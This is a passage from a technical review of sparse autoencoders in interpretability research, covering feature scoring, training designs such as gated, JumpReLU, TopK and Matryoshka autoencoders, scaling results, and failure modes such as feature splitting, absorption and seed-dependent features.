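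Reading the passages where a feature and its detector disagree can show which one is wrong. The detector for the DNA feature matches only unbroken runs of the letters A, T, C and G, so it misses "TGG AGT" because of the space. The team checked a random sample of passages, and in all but two of the disagreements the feature had correctly marked a DNA sequence that the detector's rule excluded. A low score needs this kind of inspection before anyone blames the detector, because the feature itself may be at fault.

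The neuron most similar to the base64 feature also responds to base64, but their activities have a correlation of only 0.18. The neuron also fires on code, HTML and parts of web addresses.

### Scoring features by hand

To find out how clean a typical feature is, Bricken and colleagues used the blinded ratings of 162 features and neurons. For each one, the annotator first formed an interpretation from the tokens that activated it and the tokens with high logit weights. He then gave points as follows:

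| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the annotator in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the tokens with high logit weights fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of those tokens don't fit, are their weights clearly separate from the weights of those that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14 rather than 15 because a feature with full marks for its logit weights has no poorly fitting tokens to separate out.

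The team had earlier found that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if you read only their strongest examples. The Arabic feature shows the same risk on a smaller scale, since its top activations are 98% Arabic and its weakest are mostly something else. The team therefore divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activity into 11 equal intervals, sampled examples evenly across them, and scored how well the examples in each interval fit the overall interpretation.

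The annotator scored 412 intervals in total. The median feature scored 12, and the team considers a feature quite interpretable if it scores above 8. The median neuron scored 0, which means the annotator could not form a hypothesis about its meaning. The interpretations fit high-activity intervals better than low-activity ones, so some features may have a second meaning when they activate weakly.

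Small errors of judgement cannot explain a gap of 12 points out of 14. But the only annotator was Adam Jermyn, one of the study's authors, so it is unknown how far another reader would have agreed. The logit part of the rubric also suits a one-layer model especially well. In a deeper model, a feature may work mainly through later layers, so its direct effect on the logits may reveal little about it.

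### Do the activating examples belong together?

A rater may fail to label a feature because it has no single meaning or because its meaning is hard to put into words. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem by testing features without requiring a label.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, used an intruder test on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. An evaluator reads five short passages and picks the odd one out. Four of them activate the feature at a similar strength, and the fifth activates other features but not this one. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves and averaged 65% over 56 features, and 78% on passages from the top tenth of activity. Their accuracy was over 80% for a third of the features and under 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features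 had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, so a language model can run the test on many more features.

A high score does not prove that a feature has only one meaning. Suppose a feature responds equally often to two unrelated concepts, and the intruder belongs to neither. The four activating passages all show the same concept an eighth of the time and split evenly three-eighths of the time. In both cases the intruder is the only passage without a match, so a perfect evaluator would identify it. The other half of the time, the passages split three to one, and the evaluator has to guess between two unmatched passages. Its overall score would be 75%, or 85% if one concept accounted for 90% of the feature's activity. The test is therefore much better at detecting features with no recognizable pattern than features with two meanings.

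In a second version of the test, Paulo and Belrose used five passages that all activate the feature, one of them at a different strength from the rest. If strong and weak activations meant exactly the same thing, evaluators could only guess which passage was different, and would be right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B found a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time, which rules out the idea that most features have one meaning and are simply on or off. Features that represent a single concept in degrees could explain some of this result. But when the odd passage was strong and the others weak, the model found it only around 13% of the time, which is worse than chance. A simple scale of intensity would not predict such a large difference between the two cases.

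Most other label-free measures come from work on images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced a score for models that process images and text. A separate image model turns each picture into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between pictures that activate a feature, with more weight on strong activations. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) found that this score depends on which image model supplies the vectors. Pairs of pictures have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 under CLIP, a vision-language model, and 0.07 under DINOv3, a vision-only model. Scores that use CLIP are therefore higher for reasons unrelated to the features.

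Their alternative compares the sets of features that two pictures activate. If each picture activates ten features and they share five, there are 15 distinct features in total, so the similarity is 5/15, or one third. A feature gets a high score if the pictures that activate it tend to share many other features. They tested the method on vision and vision-language models. It needs no outside image model, but it relies on the rest of the dictionary, so a poor dictionary could distort the scores.

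In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) use an index to check whether the images that activate a neuron most strongly fall into distinct clusters. They tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier. One of the index's three components needs labels, because it compares the clusters with known image categories.

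Such measures do not always agree. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) compared twelve ways of representing the activity of DINOv2, another vision model. An older matrix method called semi-NMF came first when vision-language models judged whether the top images belonged together. It came fifth on similarity in DINOv2's own activation vectors, and seventh on how well a single concept predicted a unit's activity over all images. Bağcı and colleagues describe monosemanticity as inherently hard to measure and treat all of these scores as proxies.

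### Testing for gaps and for effects

These similarity measures only use examples on which a feature fires, so none of them would reveal that the Arabic feature misses "al-". In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such gaps in the language model Gemma 2 2B. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen passages that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the feature.

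Of 1,347 features with high scores on a standard automated test of interpretability, most fired on more than half of the new passages, but 82 did not, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. Human raters, who did not know where each passage came from, compared some of the passages that failed to activate a feature with the originals. They rated 79% of these indistinguishable from text that activates the feature, and gave the same rating to 83% of passages that did activate it. The failures therefore mostly reflect gaps in the features rather than bad writing by GPT-4.1-mini. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries.

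These results cover only the more common and simpler features. The team sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million and kept 2,061. They dropped features that activated on fewer than fifteen passages in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened.

Researchers can also test a feature's effects for coherence without labelling the feature or running text through the model. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) took the ten tokens with the highest logit weights for each feature in three language models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. A feature passes if these tokens have similar spellings, the model stores similar vectors for them, and the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passes raises the logits of "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

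On average, 24% of features in the smaller Gemma model and 26% in the larger one pass. These figures depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. For each of the three criteria, they used the median value at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so an eighth of the features in that layer would pass even if the criteria were unrelated. In Llama, almost no features pass in the early layers and over half do in the last one. The pattern reversed when Liu and Deng read the encoder rows instead, to see which input tokens activate a feature. Early features in Llama mostly have recognizable inputs and late ones mostly have recognizable outputs, so a feature that fails one half of the test may pass the other.

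The passing features affect the model as their weights predict. Liu and Deng switched off 100 of them per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, the change was larger for the passing feature than for a comparable feature that had failed the test. Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because a feature that steers attention between tokens could have a single, precise function without favouring any particular next token.

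### One word with two senses

All these tests depend on what counts as one meaning, which is hard to decide for ambiguous words. A feature that fires on "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers has one meaning if each word counts as a concept, but two if each sense of a word counts separately.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) studied 407 such words in nine language models. It compared MLP activation vectors for pairs of sentences from a collection of text in which people had marked the sense of each word. In every model, the same word in two different senses produced more similar vectors than two different words with the same sense. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for different words. A neuron that fires for both kinds of bank may therefore be responding to the word itself. If so, researchers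 who count it as evidence of superposition overestimate how many unrelated concepts the model has packed together.

Sparse autoencoders do not remove this ambiguity. In dictionaries for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, between 18% and 36% of the features active on ambiguous words fired about equally for both senses. A GPT-2 dictionary four times larger had almost the same share. Ait Hou and Hwa describe such features as monosemantic for a word form rather than for a concept.

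That description fits a feature for "bank" well, but their main example less well. The example is a GPT-2 feature that fires about equally for both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. They take it to encode word form, but a feature that responds to so many different words can hardly be encoding the form of any one of them. An automatic label says the feature stands for intensifying adjectives and adverbs about sound or scale, which is far too narrow for a feature active on almost half of all inputs.

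## Later designs and larger models

The L1 penalty in the 2023 autoencoders makes every feature look weaker than it is. Researchers also have to adjust L0 by trial and error, and the penalty doesn't help with features that die during training. Most of the later designs fix one of these problems by changing how the encoder decides which features are active.

### What the penalty does to weak features

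Researchers call this underestimate "shrinkage". In the earlier example, a feature of strength 2 gets an activity of 2 − λ/2. More generally, the best activity for a feature of true strength s is s − λ/2 if s is above λ/2, and zero otherwise. With λ = 1, strengths of 2, 1 and 0.4 produce activities of 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The penalty lowers every feature that stays active by the same amount, so the weakest of them lose the largest share of their strength. Multiplying all the activities by a constant can't undo this, because the first feature needs a factor of 4/3 and the second needs a factor of 2.

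Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders. They calculated the single number by which all the reconstructions should be divided to bring them as close as possible to the original vectors. This number is 1 if there is no shrinkage and 0.75 if a feature of strength 2 is read as 1.5. For standard autoencoders on a one-layer model, it was below 1 and fell further as λ increased.

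In a theoretical analysis presented in 2026, Cui, Zhang, Wang and Wang found that standard sparse autoencoders generally shrink the true features or lose them altogether unless those features are extremely sparse. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the analysis assumes an idealized model in which the encoder and decoder share their weights.

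### Separating detection from measurement

An encoder has to detect which features are present and estimate how strong each one is. The penalty is useful for detection, because it removes weak and probably spurious activity, but it distorts the estimates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore gave each job its own part of the encoder:

f = 1[W_gate(x − b_d) + b_gate > 0] × ReLU(W_mag(x − b_d) + b_mag)

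The first factor is the gate, which equals 1 for a feature if the expression in brackets is above zero and 0 otherwise. The second factor estimates the feature's strength, which matters only when the gate is 1. Separate full matrices for the two factors would double the size of the encoder, so both factors use the same row for each feature, apart from a scaling factor. The gated design therefore needs only two extra numbers per feature.

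The gate is hard to train with gradient descent because its output, like L0, changes in jumps. The loss therefore penalizes the positive part of the gate's input instead of its output. This penalty alone would train the gate to stay closed. Another term in the loss penalizes errors when the decoder reconstructs the activation vector from the gate's inputs alone, which trains the gate to open when a feature is needed. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the gate's inputs, which the penalty shrinks, don't influence the learned directions. Performance fell when the team unfroze it.

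Running the decoder twice adds 50% to the compute for each training step. Total training time usually grows by much less, because much of that time is spent producing activation vectors or reading them from disk. To keep the comparison fair, the team gave the standard autoencoders 50% more features.

The gated design still performed better at every site tested in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, and at many it needed half as many active features for the same loss recovered. It also removed the shrinkage. Interpretability differed little in a blinded comparison of 342 features. Raters judged whether each feature was interpretable, with no counting as 0 points, maybe as 1 and yes as 2. Gated features averaged 0.13 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

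Correcting the shrinkage explains only a small part of the improvement. The team took a standard autoencoder, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a new scale and offset for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap to the gated design. Apparently the penalty had also made the standard autoencoder learn worse directions, which adjusting the strengths could not fix.

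### A threshold for each feature

Because both parts of the gated encoder use the same rows, the whole encoder is equivalent to a single layer with a different activation function, called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the encoder's reading for one feature and θ is that feature's threshold. A standard encoder can also set weak readings to zero by adding a negative constant before the ReLU, but the constant lowers strong readings too. Suppose interference produces a reading of 0.4 and a real occurrence of the feature produces 2. A ReLU with a constant of −0.5 returns 0 and 1.5, while a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 returns 0 and 2. The constant is therefore a second source of shrinkage, which would remain even without an L1 penalty.

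The experiments in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* show the effect with a training method that controls how often features fire by adjusting their constants. With ReLU, lowering a constant also weakened the feature's output, so the autoencoder had to activate more features to compensate. Switching to JumpReLU clearly improved the trade-off between sparsity and error for this method, but made almost no difference to autoencoders trained with TopK or an L1 penalty.

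Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained JumpReLU autoencoders directly, without a separate gate. They also replaced the L1 penalty with a penalty on L0 itself. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) writes the resulting loss as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Each active feature now adds λ to the loss, however strong it is. For a single feature of true strength s, leaving it off adds s² in reconstruction error, and switching it on at the correct strength adds λ. The loss is therefore lowest when the reported strength is s if s is above √λ, and zero otherwise, so weak features still disappear but the rest keep their full strength.

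The 2023 studies avoided penalizing L0 because the count and the threshold both change in jumps. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used straight-through estimators to solve this problem. The forward calculation uses the real jump, but the gradient calculation substitutes an artificial slope for readings within a region around the threshold, whose width the researcher has to choose. On Gemma 2 9B, the method rebuilt activation vectors more accurately at a given sparsity than gated and TopK autoencoders did.

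### Setting the number of active features

With any penalty, the researcher chooses λ and finds out afterwards how many features are active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used an older idea called TopK to set the number directly. The encoder calculates a reading for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

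The loss needs no sparsity penalty, so nothing pushes the surviving activities down. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of features, although some tokens probably carry much more information than others.

BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced in 2024, keeps an average of k features per token across a batch instead of exactly k for each token. Suppose k = 2 and the batch has two tokens. The largest readings are 9, 1 and 0.5 for the first token and 8, 7 and 6 for the second. TopK keeps 9 and 1 for the first token and 8 and 7 for the second, so it discards a 6 while keeping a 1. BatchTopK keeps the four largest readings overall, which are 9, 8, 7 and 6. The first token then has one feature and the second has three, which still averages two per token.

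Selecting features across a batch makes a feature's activity on a token depend on the other tokens in the batch. BatchTopK avoids this after training by using a fixed threshold estimated from the training data instead. It then works like a JumpReLU autoencoder in which all features have the same threshold. Other designs vary the number of active features in different ways. AdaptiveK, for example, predicts each input's complexity and sets k accordingly.

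| Design | Which features are active | Fault it addresses | What the researcher sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU with L1) | Those with a reading above zero | | λ |
| Gated | Those whose gate is open | Shrinkage | λ |
| JumpReLU | Those with a reading above their own threshold | Shrinkage; penalizing strength instead of number | λ and the width of the artificial slope |
| TopK | The k largest on each token | Shrinkage; indirect control of L0 | k |
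| BatchTopK | The largest in the batch, averaging k per token | An equal budget for every token | Average k |

### Reviving dead features

None of these rules prevents features from dying. With TopK, for example, a feature whose reading is never among the k largest gets no gradient. Bricken and colleagues restarted dead features at four fixed points in training, which caused sudden jumps in the loss. Gao and colleagues instead added a loss term, AuxK, that works throughout training.

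The autoencoder first rebuilds the activation vector as usual, which leaves an error e = x − x̂. AuxK then picks the dead features with the largest readings and uses them to produce an estimate ê of that error. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

where α is a small weight. Dead features now receive a gradient that turns them towards whatever the living features fail to rebuild. Once one of them is useful enough to fire normally, it leaves the dead group. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use AuxK with α = 0.0625 and treat a feature as eligible for revival after 5 million tokens without firing.

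### Comparing the designs

Researchers usually compare designs by training each one at several levels of sparsity and plotting reconstruction error or loss recovered against L0. The newer designs beat the 2023 autoencoders by this standard, but how they rank against each other is less clear. BatchTopK reconstructs activation vectors better than TopK on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe its results against JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B as mixed, as measured by how much the reconstruction worsens the model's predictions.

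Standard autoencoders tend to have many barely active features, which raise L0 without contributing much to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that removing this weak activity after training, which takes little compute, might close part of the gap to their gated design.

Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee useful features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tests usefulness with eight kinds of measurement, including how well features separate concepts and whether they help to remove knowledge from a model. The team trained more than 200 autoencoders of eight designs and found that improvements in sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably carry over to the other measurements. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries, were much better at separating concepts, although their slightly worse reconstruction would have put them near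 the bottom of a ranking based on that alone.

### A test with known directions

Synthetic data allow a more direct check, because the researcher knows which directions the autoencoder should find. The 2026 version of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* reports an experiment, highlighted by Lamsiyah and colleagues, that trained autoencoders on vectors generated from 128 known directions. The number of directions present varied from vector to vector. A direction counted as recovered if a learned one matched it with an alignment of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match.

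TopK recovered 126 of the 128 directions (98.4%) at k = 20 and 30 (23.4%) at k = 50. A larger k makes reconstruction easier, since any vector that 20 features can rebuild can also be rebuilt with up to 50. But when a vector contains fewer than k true features, the autoencoder can probably fill the remaining slots with directions that blend several true ones, which reduces the error. Reconstruction error alone would have given no reason to prefer k = 20.

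The same experiment tested Group Bias Adaptation, the paper's proposed training method. It divides the features into groups, sets a target for how often the features in each group should fire, and raises or lowers each feature's constant during training to meet that target. The rationale is that features are learned reliably when they fire as often as their concept occurs in the data. The method recovered all 128 directions when its targets covered the true frequencies, but only five when they did not. Users therefore have to choose the right range of frequencies instead of the right k.

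These results are weak evidence about which design is best for a language model, because they depend on the simple recipe used to generate the data, which had only 128 directions. An experiment in the 2025 version of the paper used 4,096 directions in 128 dimensions and added exactly three of them to make each vector. TopK did about as well as the proposed method in that experiment, and both recovered nearly all of the directions. In a real model, nobody knows the true directions, how many are present on a token or how often each one occurs. The 128-direction test does show that a badly chosen sparsity can ruin a dictionary even when reconstruction is good.

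### Scaling up in 2024

In 2024, two companies applied sparse autoencoders to the large models behind their commercial products. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic used an L1 penalty to train dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

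At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 16 million features, the largest of its kind, on activation vectors from GPT-4. With AuxK and some other changes, only 7% of its features were dead. But when the team replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Gao and colleagues also measured how reconstruction error depends on dictionary size, sparsity (k) and training compute. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) summarizes the results. The error follows power laws, so each doubling of the number of features reduces it by roughly the same percentage. If a doubling cut the error by 10%, a dictionary 1,000 times larger would still have about 35% of the original error. The fitted curves also include an irreducible term, which is error that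 remains however large the dictionary gets. The relationship with k holds only while k is small compared with the length of the activation vector.

Larger language models need more features to reach the same error at the same sparsity. Complete dictionaries for the largest models therefore take a great deal of compute, which grows with both the number of features and the size of each activation vector. The scaling laws describe only reconstruction error, so they can't be used to predict how many of the additional features will have a clear meaning.

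### Open collections

Many researchers use dictionaries that others have trained. In at least 64 of the 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed, researchers used or compared existing dictionaries.

Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, provides dictionaries for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Making it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. Llama Scope, from 2024, has 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, each with about 32,000 or 128,000 features. Qwen-Scope provides dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models. On the website Neuronpedia, anyone can look up features from many public dictionaries, along with their labels and the passages that activate them.

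*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) uses JumpReLU autoencoders from Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma, and TopK autoencoders for Qwen and Llama. When designs differ like this, a difference between two models' features may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

A public dictionary can miss a direction that changes a model's output, as Qian and Scherrer found when they studied translation in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. At a middle layer, they took the activation vector for the last token of a prompt that asked for English and copied it into a prompt that asked for another language. Across the six pairs of translation directions they tested, between 68% and 94% of the outputs were then in English. Adding a single average direction had nearly the same effect, but no set of features from the dictionary could reproduce the switch.

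One possible reason is that the missing information is in the reconstruction error, which no change to the features can reach. Qian and Scherrer measure the fidelity of a reconstruction as

1 − ‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖

This measure is stricter than the share of squared length that the reconstruction accounts for. If the squared error is 10% of the vector's squared length, the error's length is still √0.1, or about 32%, of the vector's length, so the fidelity is 68%. An error of that size could easily include a direction that matters a great deal to the model's output.

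### What training costs

A university group can train small dictionaries. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* used a single A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory for each training run. Each dictionary had about 66,000 features for one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and was trained for eight passes over about 100 million tokens.

In a more recent example, Wang and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, where activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates. Each dictionary's encoder and decoder matrices together have about 537 million weights. Training used a billion tokens in 31,250 steps, divided among eight parallel processes. At two bytes per number, storing the activation vectors would take about 8.2 terabytes, and covering every layer of several models would take far more storage and computation.

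### From tokens to passages

All the designs so far learn from one token at a time. Training rewards an autoencoder as much for rebuilding a punctuation mark as for rebuilding the topic of a paragraph, and the autoencoder must represent both with the same few active features. Wang and colleagues argue that this favors features for surface details. For example, a feature that seems to represent backtracking in an argument may actually respond to the word "wait". It would then activate on a request to wait at a door, but not when a writer drops one plan for another without using that word.

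Several groups tried larger units of text in 2026. One design averages the activation vectors over a whole turn in a conversation, and another rebuilds a step of reasoning given the text before it. Wang and colleagues instead used chunks of ordinary text, from 32 to 512 tokens long. They took pairs of neighboring chunks from the same document and ran each through the model separately, so that neither could influence the other's activation vectors. They then averaged the vectors in each chunk and trained three kinds of autoencoder on the averages:

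- Mean-Chunk rebuilds the average of the chunk it receives.
- Cross-Chunk predicts the average of the neighboring chunk.
- Joint-Chunk does both, with part of its dictionary reserved for information that helps with both tasks.

Cross-Chunk rewards learning a passage's subject rather than its exact wording, because the subject is very useful for predicting the next passage and the wording is of little use. Mean-Chunk still rewards representing any wording or formatting that survives the averaging.

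The team compared these with a BatchTopK autoencoder and a temporal autoencoder, which encourages neighboring tokens to have similar features. Both were token-level and trained on the same text. The team sampled 1,000 features from each dictionary, and a blinded judge read ten passages that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the passages shared a concept that no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. By this test, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK.

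The difference was larger when the researchers rewrote passages to keep the backtracking but remove the usual verbal cues, such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's best feature for backtracking still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the token-level features detected under 5%. On the original passages, the temporal autoencoder detected the most reasoning.

Cross-Chunk did best at matching passages from the same document that had few words in common. The correct partner was among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal autoencoder. This task closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training task, so some advantage was to be expected. The researchers also had to average the token-level dictionaries' features over each passage, which those autoencoders were not trained for.

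Averaging also makes it easy to miss brief features, such as one for a single digit or a closing bracket. A feature that is present at strength 2 on just one token adds only 2/128, or about 0.016, to the average of a 128-token chunk. When a chunk-level feature fires, its activity doesn't show which token was responsible, so it is poorly suited to explaining why the model predicted a particular next word. The results come from one layer of one model, and it is too early to say how far they apply to others.

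## Where learned directions fail to match single concepts

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder measures reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, not whether each feature matches a concept. Features match single concepts only when using one feature per concept also gives the lowest loss. In several common situations, a different set of features gives a lower loss.

### Splitting

Researchers use the term feature splitting when a single feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, while their dictionary of 4,096 features had three. They also found many features for the word "the", each active in a different kind of text. In a larger dictionary, the feature for "the" in mathematical prose was replaced by separate features for different branches of mathematics.

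Splitting lowers the loss because the activation vectors for "the" vary with the subject of the text. Different nouns follow the word in a topology paper than in a recipe, for example. A single feature can reconstruct only what these vectors share. With one feature per subject, the autoencoder reconstructs more of each vector and still needs only one active feature. Splitting almost any cluster of vectors lowers the loss in the same way, so a larger dictionary tends to contain finer divisions whether or not the language model treats the parts differently.

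Splitting a feature is easier to justify if the resulting features have different effects. For example, two features for "the" might raise the logits of different nouns, in which case the distinction affects the model's output. If both raise the logits of the same nouns, the split may only reflect the size of the dictionary.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting with a spelling task. They trained a classifier to recognize a token's first letter from a single feature, then from two features, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra feature raised the F1 score, a measure of classifier performance with a maximum of 1, by more than 0.03. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, the letter L had two features, one for "l" and one for "L". The researchers consider this kind of split fairly harmless, since both halves are easy to find and a researcher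 may want either one L feature or two.

Splitting may also be reversible. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. As the dictionaries grew, the best feature for words beginning with "a" first got worse and then recovered. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest one. Excessive sparsity may therefore cause much of the splitting, though nobody has shown this recovery for token-level dictionaries of a language model.

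### Absorption

Splitting produces several features that are each easy to understand. In absorption, a general feature remains but stops firing on particular cases that a more specific feature covers.

Suppose p and c are perpendicular unit vectors, where p is the direction for "starts with S" and c is the direction for everything else about the word "short". The activation vector for "short" is p + c, while the vectors for other words that start with S contain p without c.

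A dictionary with one feature along p and one along c reconstructs p + c exactly with activities of 1 and 1, so the L1 penalty applies to a total of 2. If the second feature instead points along p + c, its unit direction is (p + c)/√2, because that vector has length √2. An activity of √2, about 1.41, then reconstructs "short" exactly. The "starts with S" feature must be inactive on "short", but it can still represent every other S word with the same penalty as before. Absorption therefore lowers the penalty while keeping reconstruction exact. Designs that limit the number of active features also favor absorption, because "short" now needs one feature instead of two.

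The autoencoder can also get there gradually. If the second feature's direction contains c plus a fraction δ of p, the activities for "short" add up to

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which is 2 at δ = 0, 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. The total falls the whole way, so gradient descent meets no barrier. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this without rescaling the combined direction to length one, and the cost in their proof falls from 2 to 1.

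A single-layer encoder can produce this pattern. If the encoder row for "starts with S" is p − c, its dot product is 1 with p and 0 with p + c, so the feature fires on other words that start with S but not on "short".

The argument requires the specific concept to occur only with the general one, as "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues tested this with four artificial concepts whose directions were at right angles to one another. When the concepts occurred independently, an L1 autoencoder recovered all four. When one could occur only alongside another, the autoencoder absorbed the general concept into the specific one but still recovered the other two perfectly. If the specific concept occurred alone 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general feature fired more weakly instead of not firing at all.

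They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. One feature at layer 3 detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", where a feature for that specific word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After they removed the S component from the feature's direction, switching it off had no significant effect, which shows that this component was responsible.

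To measure how common absorption is, the team looked for tokens whose first letter a probe identifies correctly even though none of the main features for that letter activates. They then checked whether one other feature, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens the probe gets right. It probably underestimates absorption, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several features share the effect. The team found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more frequent in larger and sparser dictionaries.

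This is a serious problem for anyone using a feature as a detector. A feature for deceptive text could activate on clear examples of deception and still miss the kinds that have their own features.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

The main repair so far changes the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arranged 65,536 features in a fixed order and required the first 2,048 to rebuild the activation vector on their own. The first 6,144 must do so too, then the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all of them. The loss adds up the five squared errors:

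‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest group and x̂₅ the whole dictionary. As with AuxK, a further term revives dead features.

In the example above, suppose the "starts with S" feature is in the smallest group and the "short" feature is in a later one. If the "starts with S" feature fires on "short", the smallest group reconstructs p and leaves an error of ‖c‖² = 1. If absorption stops it from firing, the group reconstructs nothing and the error is ‖p + c‖² = 2. Absorption now increases the error in every group that lacks the specific feature. Two features in the same group can still absorb each other, because every reconstruction that can use one can also use the other.

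In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". With 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 features also had a separate feature for "Lily", but its general feature for female words still fired on the name.

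On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features, Bussmann and colleagues compared the design with BatchTopK:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

An absorption rate of 0.49 is very high for a dictionary of fairly ordinary size and sparsity. The Matryoshka repair takes about 50% more training time and lowers reconstruction by two percentage points. When Bussmann and colleagues put the rebuilt vectors back into the model, the extra damage to its predictions was small and nearly vanished at higher L0. Matryoshka dictionaries held steady or improved on most tests as they grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs often got worse.

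All the absorption measurements here use first letters, which are easy to check but may not be typical concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting does not guarantee that the same features will appear in another training run.

### Different seeds, different features

Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

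The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that matches the features of one dictionary one-to-one with those of the other and maximizes the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the directions. They counted a feature as shared if both runs matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For a dictionary of 131,072 features on an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even across nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

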